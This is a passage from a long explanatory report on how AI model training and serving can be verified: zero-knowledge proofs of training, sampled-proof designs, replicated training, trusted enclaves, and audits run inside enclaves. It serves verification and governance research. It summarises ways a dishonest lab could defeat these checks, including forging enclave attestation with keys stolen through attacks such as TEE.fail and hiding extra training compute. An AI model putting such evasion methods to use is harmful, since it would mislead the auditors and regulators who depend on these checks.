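Finally, the proofs have to form a chain, with each one starting from the fingerprint on which the previous one ended. Otherwise, a developer could swap in a different model between steps. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system called Kaizen that chains steps this way without fixing their number in advance. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, a single machine would need about 28 years to prove a million steps.

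### Proofs of individual steps

Training repeats the same kinds of matrix multiplication, so Sun and colleagues' prover stacks the matrices from different layers and steps into one block and proves the products together with sumcheck. A stack of 1,024 products needs ten extra rounds instead of 1,024 separate proofs. The proof does not have to follow the order of training, because the commitments already fix each step's inputs and outputs.

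In 2023, zkDL could prove a training update on a batch of 64 images in under a second, for an eight-layer network with just over 10 million weights. Kaizen took much longer for a network of about the same size, so the number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. An image network may reuse each weight at many positions in a picture, and the two systems also combine their proofs differently. zkDL does not hide the network's design or the training procedure, which the developer and the inspector agree on beforehand. Its proof shows only that the developer trained on the data it committed to, and would still be valid if that data were stolen.

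Proving how a language model was trained became feasible for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than full training. LoRA fine-tunes an existing model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Xia and colleagues tested VeriLoRA, which proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of one LoRA step. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, this took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours of proving, which a hospital or a bank might accept for a model it depends on. But the proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it can't show how the original model's weights, up to 13 billion of them, were produced. It also covers only an integer version of the arithmetic.

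A developer could also prove only some of the training steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that produce proofs for randomly chosen parts of the training. This saves proving time but can miss a short deviation. It also notes that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which procedure the proof covers. For a leading lab, that procedure may be as valuable a secret as the data.

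### Proving the result instead

An outcome proof leaves out the training steps and shows only that the final weights meet some test. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), the test is whether the weights are close to the best possible ones. This suits simple models whose error, plotted against the weights, forms a bowl with one lowest point. Language models have no single lowest point, so the test does not work for them.

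Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October, measure the result on new text instead. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The lab commits to its weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the lab.
4. The lab runs the committed model on the texts and proves its score in zero knowledge.

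The lab fixes the model's weights before it sees the texts, so it cannot train the model on them. The default score is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and 25 per cent gives 1.39. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical papers cut the loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99. That corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 27 to 37 per cent, a large enough change for a test to detect. The same training raised the loss on the model's original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, so a lab could pass a test on one subject with a model that had got worse at others.

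The proof contains one forward pass, so proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking takes under half a second. The lab also has to commit to the weights once, which would take about half an hour at 13 billion. The team estimated the proving times by timing the main operations separately on artificial data of the right dimensions, filling some gaps by interpolation, and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof of a real model.

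The scheme proves nothing about the training data, the backward pass or the updates, so a lab could copy a rival's weights and pass. The auditor can check for a particular text by measuring the model's loss on it, since a very low loss often means that the model has memorised the text. A suspiciously low loss on the novelist's book is some evidence that the lab trained on it, but a higher loss does not show that the lab left the book out.

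zkLLMPoT would not suit the biological weapons test, because the lab sees the test texts once its weights are fixed. The method is better suited to tests whose contents are harmless and which the auditor can replace each time.

### Proving one property

Some property claims still require a proof of every step. Training with differential privacy, for instance, limits how far any single record moves the weights and then adds random noise, so a regulator needs proof that no step skipped the noise. Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system, took 100 hours for a model with only about 41,000 weights and needed the auditor online throughout, according to Liang and colleagues. Xia and colleagues report that a later system, VeriDP, handles up to 11.2 million weights and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core. At that rate, one pass over 50,000 records would take about five hours to five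 days.

A process proof can include rules about data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a LoRA system in which the proof fails if the developer swaps in a record that the declared policy excludes, exceeds a quota for some kind of data, or skips or reorders an update. The records and gradients stay secret. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, though the model's size is not reported. Someone still has to decide which records the policy excludes and label them correctly. If a list of copyrighted books omits a title, the developer can train on that book and still produce a valid proof.

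| System | Date | Kind of claim | Largest model | Reported cost | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 2023 | Process | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step | Whether the committed data were lawful |
| Kaizen | 2024 | Process | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step | Whether the committed data were lawful |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | Process, for one fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step | How the original model was trained |
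| VeriDP | By 2026 | Property: privacy noise | 11 million weights | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record | Whether the model is any good |
| zkLLMPoT | October 2026 | Outcome | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, summed from separate tests | How, and on what, the lab trained the model |

### Two estimates for a frontier model

The EU's threshold covers models much larger than any in the table. Estimates of how much a proof would add to their training cost differ by a factor of millions, largely because they measure different things.

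*Verifying International Agreements on AI* roughly estimates that, as of early 2025, zero-knowledge proofs increased the computing needed for inference about 500,000 times. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one new token, while an ordinary server running the same model on the same GPU produced 668 tokens a second (803 × 668 ≈ 536,000).

That figure counts only the new token. The 803-second proof also covered the 2,048 tokens of text that the model read. Xia and colleagues divide by that number and get 0.39 seconds per token, which would be an overhead of about 260 times at the same server speed. Dividing by the tokens read fits training better, because a model in training learns from every token in a text at once. But 260 is too low, because GPUs read text much faster than they write it, and neither figure includes the backward pass or the update.

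Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the 500,000 figure as an estimate for training and say their own design would cost about 100,000 times less. They estimate that it would add 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's costs. The two approaches do different jobs, since the 500,000 figure is for proving a whole computation, while their design records the whole run and proves only a small sample of it.

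### Recording the whole run and proving a sample

The design combines several tools from earlier sections. It works as follows for a run with a single large model:

1. Before training, the lab publishes one fingerprint that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification. The specification describes a training step in detail, including the model's design, the number format and the order of the data.
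2. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The lab runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This ties the published fingerprint to work on real hardware.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the lab publishes the results as a chain. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step.
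4. Network taps hash the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, a lab could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened.
5. After a stretch of the chain is fixed, the auditor picks a step, a set of values and some random positions within it. The lab reruns the step from stored weights and proves that the chosen values match both the hashes and the specified arithmetic.

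Cankaya's inspection system also samples from records that the operator has already committed to, but it reruns the work in a sealed room. In the proof-based method, the lab reruns the work on its own machines and sends only a proof of about 200 kilobytes. The auditor never sees the weights, the data or the specification.

The proofs also cover the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, instead of an integer version. This rules out the fast random check on matrix products, because it multiplies in a different order, which rounds differently, so an honest result would fail. The prover instead shows that a random sample of entries is exactly right. A sample of 4,605 entries would miss a change to 1 per cent of a matrix only once in 10²⁰ attempts. Most of the saving comes from this sampling, since proving every entry of every matrix would take roughly 100,000 times as much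 work.

For a compute threshold, each step's proof would add that step's operations to a running total and show that the total is still under the declared limit. A lab that wanted to hide extra computing could use a larger model, more data or more steps:

- If the real weight matrices are wider than the specification says, opening even one committed weight at the start exposes the mismatch. Extra layers break the links between the hashes.
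- If the lab trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use text that is missing from the committed dataset. Each random check then has an even chance of catching it, so seven checks succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99.2 per cent.
- If the lab runs extra steps, the taps record more rounds of traffic between servers than the chain has entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks aimed only at these tricks would cost 15,000 to 25,000 dollars. The checks would not detect a second training run in a building without taps.

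### What a 100-million-dollar run would cost to check

An overhead of 500,000 times would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $50 trillion, close to half of the world's annual economic output. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add $2 million to $10 million, mostly to make the GPUs give identical results every time, which the proofs need.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
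|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2 million dollars | Measured on eight GPUs with a 7-billion-weight model |
| Hashing during training | 0.5 to 1.5 million dollars | Target for an improved program |
| Sampled proofs | 0.33 million dollars | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Storing the last 100 sets of weights | Under 0.1 million dollars | Calculated |

The sampled proofs are cheap because few of them are large. The sample budget covers 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, 600 checks of one or several layers, and ten checks of a full step at about $14,000 each. Proving all 100,000 training steps at the full-step price would cost the lab $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of training.

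Even if all 10,610 checks fell on different steps, a lab that slipped one forbidden step into the 100,000 would have about a nine in ten chance that no check touched it. Most checks that did touch it would cover only one of its operations. The design is much better at confirming the overall size and shape of a run than at ruling out a single poisoned batch. The storage estimate of about 81 terabytes covers only the last 100 steps. To answer challenges about any step, the lab would have to keep 81 petabytes of weights or replay the training from saved checkpoints.

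### Estimates and open problems

Only the first row of the table is based on a direct measurement of training speed, made on a model about one-sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6 per cent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent at 8,192, and could be greater for longer texts. Frontier labs also split each layer across several GPUs in one server, and making that communication repeatable with today's software could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time each step takes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the real slowdown to be smaller, and propose a custom program to avoid it. They say that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and that proving each multiplication could take half or nearly double the computation they estimated.

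The design excludes mixture-of-experts models. Such a model routes each token to a subset of its weights as it runs, so the lab would also have to commit to the routing and prove it. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, so a lab could not currently use both systems on the same model.

Reinforcement learning is excluded as well. In this kind of training, which usually follows the main run, the model learns from scores on its own answers, so the lab would have to prove how those answers were produced and scored. Developers now rely heavily on both techniques. The design also excludes training spread over several data centres and cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server.

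Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and single out three. One is a repeatable version of the attention step that slows it by less than 5 per cent, since current versions slow it by 23 to 82 per cent. Another is a reliable way to match the bytes on the network with the numbers inside the model. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has produced even for a language model with a million weights. They say the protocol will need a new design if that proof turns out to be impossible, so their title's claim that verification "is possible" is a prediction.

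Hardware faults also make verification harder. GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting it, perhaps once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors, and someone cheating could hide deliberate changes among them.

The team thinks a usable prototype could be ready within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if work on the open problems goes well. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips are six to ten years away.

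### Saved checkpoints and replicated training

Other methods need less computation but check training without proving it. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the weights at regular points along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier reruns training between some of these points and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Forging the record would supposedly take as much work as training honestly.

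Later researchers found ways to fake the records. Because GPUs round differently, the verifier has to accept small differences in the weights, and a forger only has to stay within that tolerance. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a version that resists several of the known forgeries. It relies on models doing unusually well on text they have just been trained on, which may not always happen.

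*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the tolerance instead. A client who becomes suspicious of a company it paid to train a model hires an auditor, who repeats the training with the same data, settings and random numbers. Each side saves its weights at the same points and builds a Merkle tree over them. If the roots match, the training was correct. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes down the tree until they find the first point at which their weights differ. A judge can then rerun only the disputed stretch and decide who was wrong. A company that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

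This works only if honest parties get identical weights. Srivastava and colleagues have the company and the auditor calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which usually removes small differences between their GPUs. But if one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded numbers near the halfway point, and the auditor copies those choices. Copying the rounding direction for other numbers could create new mismatches. If the company rounds 1.9999 up to 2 and the auditor has 2.0001, copying "up" would give 3.

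With this method, three different types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. To keep errors low, proof-of-learning would need to compare weights at every step, which would take more than 140 times as much storage as this method.

The auditor needs access to the training data and enough computing power to repeat the run. Repeating a $100 million run would cost roughly another $100 million and require an auditor that has thousands of GPUs and that the lab trusts with its secrets. A small company checking a fine-tuning service can meet both conditions much more easily.

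A regulator who wants to know only that no large training took place may not need to check any of the work in detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests arranging some chips in fixed groups that are impractical for training, then inspecting only the remaining ones. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes protocols that test a data centre's work for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. The operator could keep its models and data secret and keep serving customers while the regulator confirmed that no frontier training was happening.

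## Running the check inside a trusted enclave

Designers have to tailor a cryptographic proof to the computation it covers, which is one reason the proposed proofs of training leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. An enclave avoids this difficulty because the chip runs the ordinary program at close to its normal speed and signs a statement identifying that program. But anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and everyone with physical access to it.

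### A session from start to finish

In the lab's case, the lab could load its weights into an enclave on a rented server, and the evaluator could send her 400 questions there. Suppose both have read the source code of the program that runs the model and marks the answers. A session then goes like this:

1. Measured boot. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and a protected part of the hardware folds every hash into a running value. If the value so far is V and the next piece is S, the new value is hash(V, hash(S)). The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece, so changing one line of the operating system produces a different measurement.
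2. New keys. The program in the enclave creates a private key, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key. Other people can use the public key to encrypt messages to the enclave and to check its signatures.
3. Attestation. The evaluator sends a random number. The processor puts it into a report with the measurement and the hash of the public key, then signs the report with a key that the chip maker has certified. The random number shows her that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
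4. Comparison. She checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is hers, and that the measurement is the one she expects. If the program always compiles to the same file, she can work out the expected measurement from the source code. She also checks that the operator has turned off debugging features, which could let it look inside the enclave.
5. Key release. She encrypts the key to her questions with the enclave's public key and sends it. The lab makes the same checks and releases the key to its weights. In a commercial service, a program called a keyserver does this automatically.
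6. Computation. The program decrypts the weights and questions, checks that the weights match the fingerprint M, runs the model and marks the answers.
7. Signed output. The program signs M, the fingerprint of the questions and the verdict with its private key. Anyone who has the attestation report can confirm that the verdict came from that program.

The check against M in the sixth step is easy to leave out, but it matters because the measurement covers only the software that the server loaded at startup, and the weights usually arrive later. If the program did not hash the weights, the evaluator would know only that a trustworthy program had tested some model. The source of the expected measurement also matters, as it does for a model's fingerprint. If a customer gets it from the provider, a match shows only that the provider is running the software it chose.

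### What it costs on AI chips

Large models run on GPUs, so an enclave on the main processor is not enough. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPUs, first on the H100 and now on newer chips such as the B200. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe this on a server with Intel processors. The links between the processor and the GPUs carry encrypted data, as do the links between GPUs. Each GPU produces its own signed report and releases the session keys only after the whole chain of reports has been verified.

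The GPU needs its own report because the server's operator decides which devices to connect. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, therefore requires the enclave to get a signed token from the GPU to confirm that it is the expected device in the expected state. The scheme assumes the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described and does not cover physical attacks such as swapping one GPU for another.

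Confidential mode slows a model mainly by delaying communication between the processor and the GPU, and barely slows the arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 instructions to produce the next token for eight users. That adds 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds, to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. The server's output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. When the researchers bundled all of a step's instructions together in a synthetic test, the step took only 4 per cent longer.

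Published overheads therefore depend heavily on the software and the workload. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports an overhead of less than 10 per cent on a rented H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger loss on the same kind of chip. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found an even larger one when a server repeatedly swapped models in and out of GPU memory. The last two papers divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, which gives a higher percentage than dividing by the faster one. Wang and colleagues' gap of 17.7 per cent, for example, is a 15 per cent loss of speed. The table converts both papers' figures to the share of speed lost.

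| Source | Hardware | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Inference, 7 billion weights | Under 10 per cent |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference, 7 and 30 billion weights | 15 and 17 per cent of speed |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Inference with models swapped in and out | 31 to 41 per cent of speed |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, 8 billion weights, unmodified software | 34 to 39 per cent of speed |
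| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, 72 billion weights, modified software | Usually about 1 per cent of speed, 6.5 at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Inference, 229 billion weights, modified software | About 3 per cent of speed |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training, 41 to 43 billion weights | Each step takes 11 to 13 per cent longer |

The unmodified software loses so much speed because it waits for each token to travel back over the encrypted link before starting the next step. Asad and Grunseid moved this transfer into the background, a change the standard serving programs did not yet include. They work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low slowdown figures, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity on a single H100. Their larger model also reached its limit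 sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

### Models that span many chips

When several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results at every layer. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting this traffic cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent and made short messages about four times slower. Customers lose less speed on longer answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while they read the question. With questions of 1,024 tokens, the 229-billion-weight model lost 14 per cent of its speed on answers of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent on answers of 2,048. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the typical loss to 1.5 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the throughput.

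Training involves far more traffic between GPUs, and software changes can't remove the overhead of encrypting it. With 8-bit numbers, which normally speed up training, the slowdown from confidential mode grew to 24 per cent per step, because communication was a larger share of a shorter step.

These figures all come from within one server. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, and the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. A model of that size has to span several servers. Confidential mode currently blocks the direct route between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to pass through both main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this affects performance. A newer standard would let the GPU and the network card join the enclave directly and avoid the detour, but their equipment did not yet support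 it. The workshop report concludes that today's confidential computing is generally not practical for large-scale training or for serving the largest models.

### Who checks the attestation in practice

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device automatically checks the servers' attestation and encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect the code the servers should be running. But Apple designs the servers' chips and certifies their keys, so users and researchers still have to trust Apple's hardware.

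Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. noze reports that it uses AMD's enclaves for the servers that receive requests and a protected platform built on Google's own AI chips to run the models. Google's technical brief states that a machine gets its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values", so Google compares the measurements itself, against values it chose. A customer learns that Google has set up the check, but can't tell from it what software a given value stands for.

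In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Because not every AI chip fully supports confidential computing, the design puts a small program, the loader, in an isolated virtual machine. The loader decrypts the weights and the customer's text, passes them to the AI chip, and encrypts the reply. Most of the serving software stays outside the virtual machine and can change often, because it never handles readable data. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs a program only after several engineers have reviewed it.

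A security chip measures each stage of the loader's startup, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the result is correct. Whoever runs the keyserver therefore decides what counts as trustworthy. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers, which would let a customer's representative refuse to release the keys. Without such an arrangement, a customer has to take Anthropic's word that the check took place. The design also relies on cloud companies to keep the buildings and the underlying system software secure. Anthropic calls the design "just a sketch" and doesn't promise to offer it as a product.

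### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have broken the main guarantees of Intel's and AMD's server enclaves. Some attacks need physical access to the machine, and others need only control of its software.

| Attack | Published | What failed | Equipment and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Secrecy of data in Intel and AMD enclaves | A circuit board costing under 50 euros and limited access to the motherboard |
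| WireTap | 2025 | Secrecy of data and attestation keys in an older type of Intel enclave | Physical access to the memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Secrecy and attestation on recent Intel and AMD servers, and attestation of NVIDIA GPUs | Equipment costing under 1,000 dollars, physical access and control of the operating system |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Integrity of programs in AMD enclaves | Administrator-level control of the server |
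| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors | May 2026 | The secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys | Software only |

TEE.fail is the attack that matters most for checking AI systems. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that an attacker with the stolen keys can run an AI model without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the team behind the attack also forged an Intel report containing a nonsensical measurement, and that Intel's system gave the report its highest trust rating. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 in the forum post. A dishonest lab that ran its own servers could use such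 a key to read the evaluator's questions and give itself a pass.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to how current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change.

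The companies' position is hard to reconcile with one of the main reasons for buying an enclave, which is to protect data from the company that owns the machine. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues at the University of Birmingham, says that data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide access to the motherboard, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. Flashbots, a company that runs Ethereum infrastructure in enclaves, answered that the TEE.fail team had attacked a copy of its system in a laboratory. It considers its live system safe from such attacks because it restricts who may run the machines. *TEE Anchor* likewise finds that closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, so in both cases the data's safety depends on controlling access to the machines as much as on encryption.

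Companies have been more willing to patch flaws that attackers can exploit through software than flaws that require physical access. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one software flaw, StackWarp, let whoever controlled a server run malicious code inside a customer's enclave. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) lists five generations of AMD processors as vulnerable. According to Aviatrix, a security company, AMD had issued updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers announced the flaw, and further firmware fixes were still to come. AMD has also patched one flaw that requires physical access, as an extra precaution, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

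Updates do not help once the secret behind the signatures has leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted that secret from an AMD Milan processor, introduced in 2021, without touching the hardware. Anyone who has the secret can sign reports as that chip, including reports that it has the latest security updates.

### One chip, two verdicts

Two parties can receive the same attestation report and reasonably disagree about whether to believe it. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot service from an American cloud company and mainly fears a curious employee there or a hacker who breaks into its software. The chip maker has no reason to help either of them and would lose business if it did, and the cloud company guards its buildings and installs updates. The hospital can sensibly accept the report, since it already trusts these companies with much of its other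 data.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training, and each accepts attestation reports from Intel and NVIDIA chips in the other's data centres. Chinese inspectors checking an American site have to consider that the American government could order the chip maker to sign attestation reports for a fake enclave, the danger that Allen and colleagues pointed out.

American inspectors are better placed, because they have less reason to suspect the chip maker. But the Chinese operator keeps the servers in its own building for years, and the TEE.fail attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. If China used its own chips instead, the American inspectors would also have to trust a Chinese chip maker.

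*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of tools. It rates 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI models and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the AI system itself.

### Tamper-evident boxes, open chips and flexible guarantees

Proposals to narrow this gap try either to keep people away from the hardware or to let more people inspect it. The simplest is a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that prevents people from opening a server or at least records that someone did. It targets attacks like Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which require physical access to the memory. Speakers at the AViD workshop also discussed using the hardware's own physical properties to detect tampering. These measures make covert attacks harder, but a state that no longer minds being caught can still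 open the case.

*TEE Anchor* supplements the chip maker's signature with an organisation's endorsement. If the organisation vouches only for servers in its own guarded data centres, a key stolen from a server elsewhere is of little use. This would help a company that trusts the organisation, but rival states would first have to agree on which organisation to trust.

Open hardware addresses distrust of the chip maker. If engineers publish a chip's design, each side can search it for hidden features. But someone would still have to show that the factory built the published design, which Cankaya considers close to impossible for an advanced chip. The approach therefore looks more promising for small security processors and sensors than for GPUs. The workshop report describes open hardware as a direction for development and sets no date.

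Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would combine these ideas. Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each AI chip come with a security processor that both sides could audit, and that a tamper-resistant enclosure surround the chip and processor. The processor would monitor how the chip was used and enforce rules that the parties could later update. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests using such hardware to log training runs and to limit how much computing a chip will do for programs without attestation. Chip makers could then sell powerful chips more widely, with the limits built in.

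FlexHEG is also the slowest of these options, because manufacturers would have to build new hardware and operators would have to install it. On Ansari's scale, a mechanism that only needs integration takes two to three years, and one that still lacks key components takes five to ten. FlexHEG seems to belong in the second group, which would roughly match the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for purpose-built verification chips. Chips already in use would need retrofitting, replacement or some other kind of monitoring, such as network taps. A FlexHEG device would also need a signing key, which somebody would have to manage.

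### Enclaves compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves need far less hardware than proofs. The service described earlier, which handles a million requests a day, would need 108 H100s to prove every answer at FlashProve's speed. Processing those requests takes between one and one and a half H100s, by Anthropic's comparison, and confidential mode would add only about a third of a GPU, even with the larger of the losses Wang and colleagues report. An enclave can also run the ordinary floating-point model, which avoids the mismatch between the model a provider serves and the one it can prove.

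A customer who relies on an attestation report has to trust the chip maker, the cloud company and the programmers of the software inside the enclave. With a FlashProve proof, she has to trust only the proof's mathematical assumptions and the program that checks it.

The two tools differ most when a secret leaks. Verifiers often accept reports from any genuine chip of the right type, so a thief who extracts the key from one server can forge reports for any number of enclaves that appear to run approved software. The chip maker can revoke the key if it learns of the theft, but it may have no reason to investigate if the attack leaves no trace. A verifier can limit the damage by accepting reports only from chips on a fixed list, though this does not help if the thief's server is on the list.

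FlashProve and Sable have no equivalent key. Someone who stole every secret the provider had, including the weights, still could not prove a false statement. Some other proof systems begin with a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

A provider could use both tools by running every request in an enclave and generating zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the answers. Someone with a stolen attestation key could fake the enclave's reports but not the proofs, so the sample would soon expose regular substitution of a cheaper model. It would not reveal whether anyone had read the customers' questions, because a provider that copied every question could still answer them all with the correct model.

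## Auditing a model without seeing its weights

An enclave or a proof can show a customer that her answer came from the model with fingerprint M. That helps her only if someone independent has tested the model and she can look up the result. The lab and the evaluator therefore have to run the 400-question test without seeing each other's secrets, then link the result to M.

### The audit as a procedure

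With commitments, an enclave and a public log, the audit could run like this:

1. The lab registers M in the log, and the evaluator registers Q, the fingerprint of her questions. From then on the lab can't retrain the model, and the evaluator can't swap in harder questions, without registering a new fingerprint.
2. Both sides read and approve the marking program G and the settings S, and register a hash of each.
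3. The test runs in an enclave, as in the session described earlier, except that the program also checks the questions against Q.
4. The program signs a statement containing the four fingerprints and the word "pass" or "fail", sends it to the log and erases everything else.
5. When the lab sells an answer, it attaches an attestation or a proof that the answer came from M. The customer looks up M in the log and finds the verdict.

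The fourth step sends the verdict straight to the log because the lab could otherwise hide a failure. In OpenMined's PySyft, the parties decide beforehand whether one or both of them receive the result.

The marking program is the most difficult part. For a multiple-choice test, it only has to compare letters. But if the model writes a paragraph about growing a bacterium, the program has to determine whether the paragraph is right, perhaps by comparing it with a reference answer or passing it to a second AI model to judge. The second model's weights would also need a fingerprint, and the lab might dispute marks on answers it is not allowed to read. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff read and judged the answers themselves, so they learned much more than a score.

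### Audits inside enclaves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that covers nearly all of these steps. The auditor agrees on the questions and marking code with a regulator, and the developer never sees them. The enclave runs the model and the marking code in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops malicious code in either from altering the result. Another enclave serves customers, and it loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. It returns each answer with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. If an audited model gives a dangerous answer, the customer can take the statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The operator of a self-driving car could likewise show a court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

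The team used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second at 12 cents per 100,000, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running without an enclave.

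This overhead matters less for the audit than for serving customers. If the lab's model wrote 100,000 tokens in answering the 400 questions, the test would take about 15 hours in the enclave instead of eight minutes, but the lab has to run it only once per version. Paying 48 times as much for every customer's answer would be prohibitively expensive. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest it would be much smaller still.

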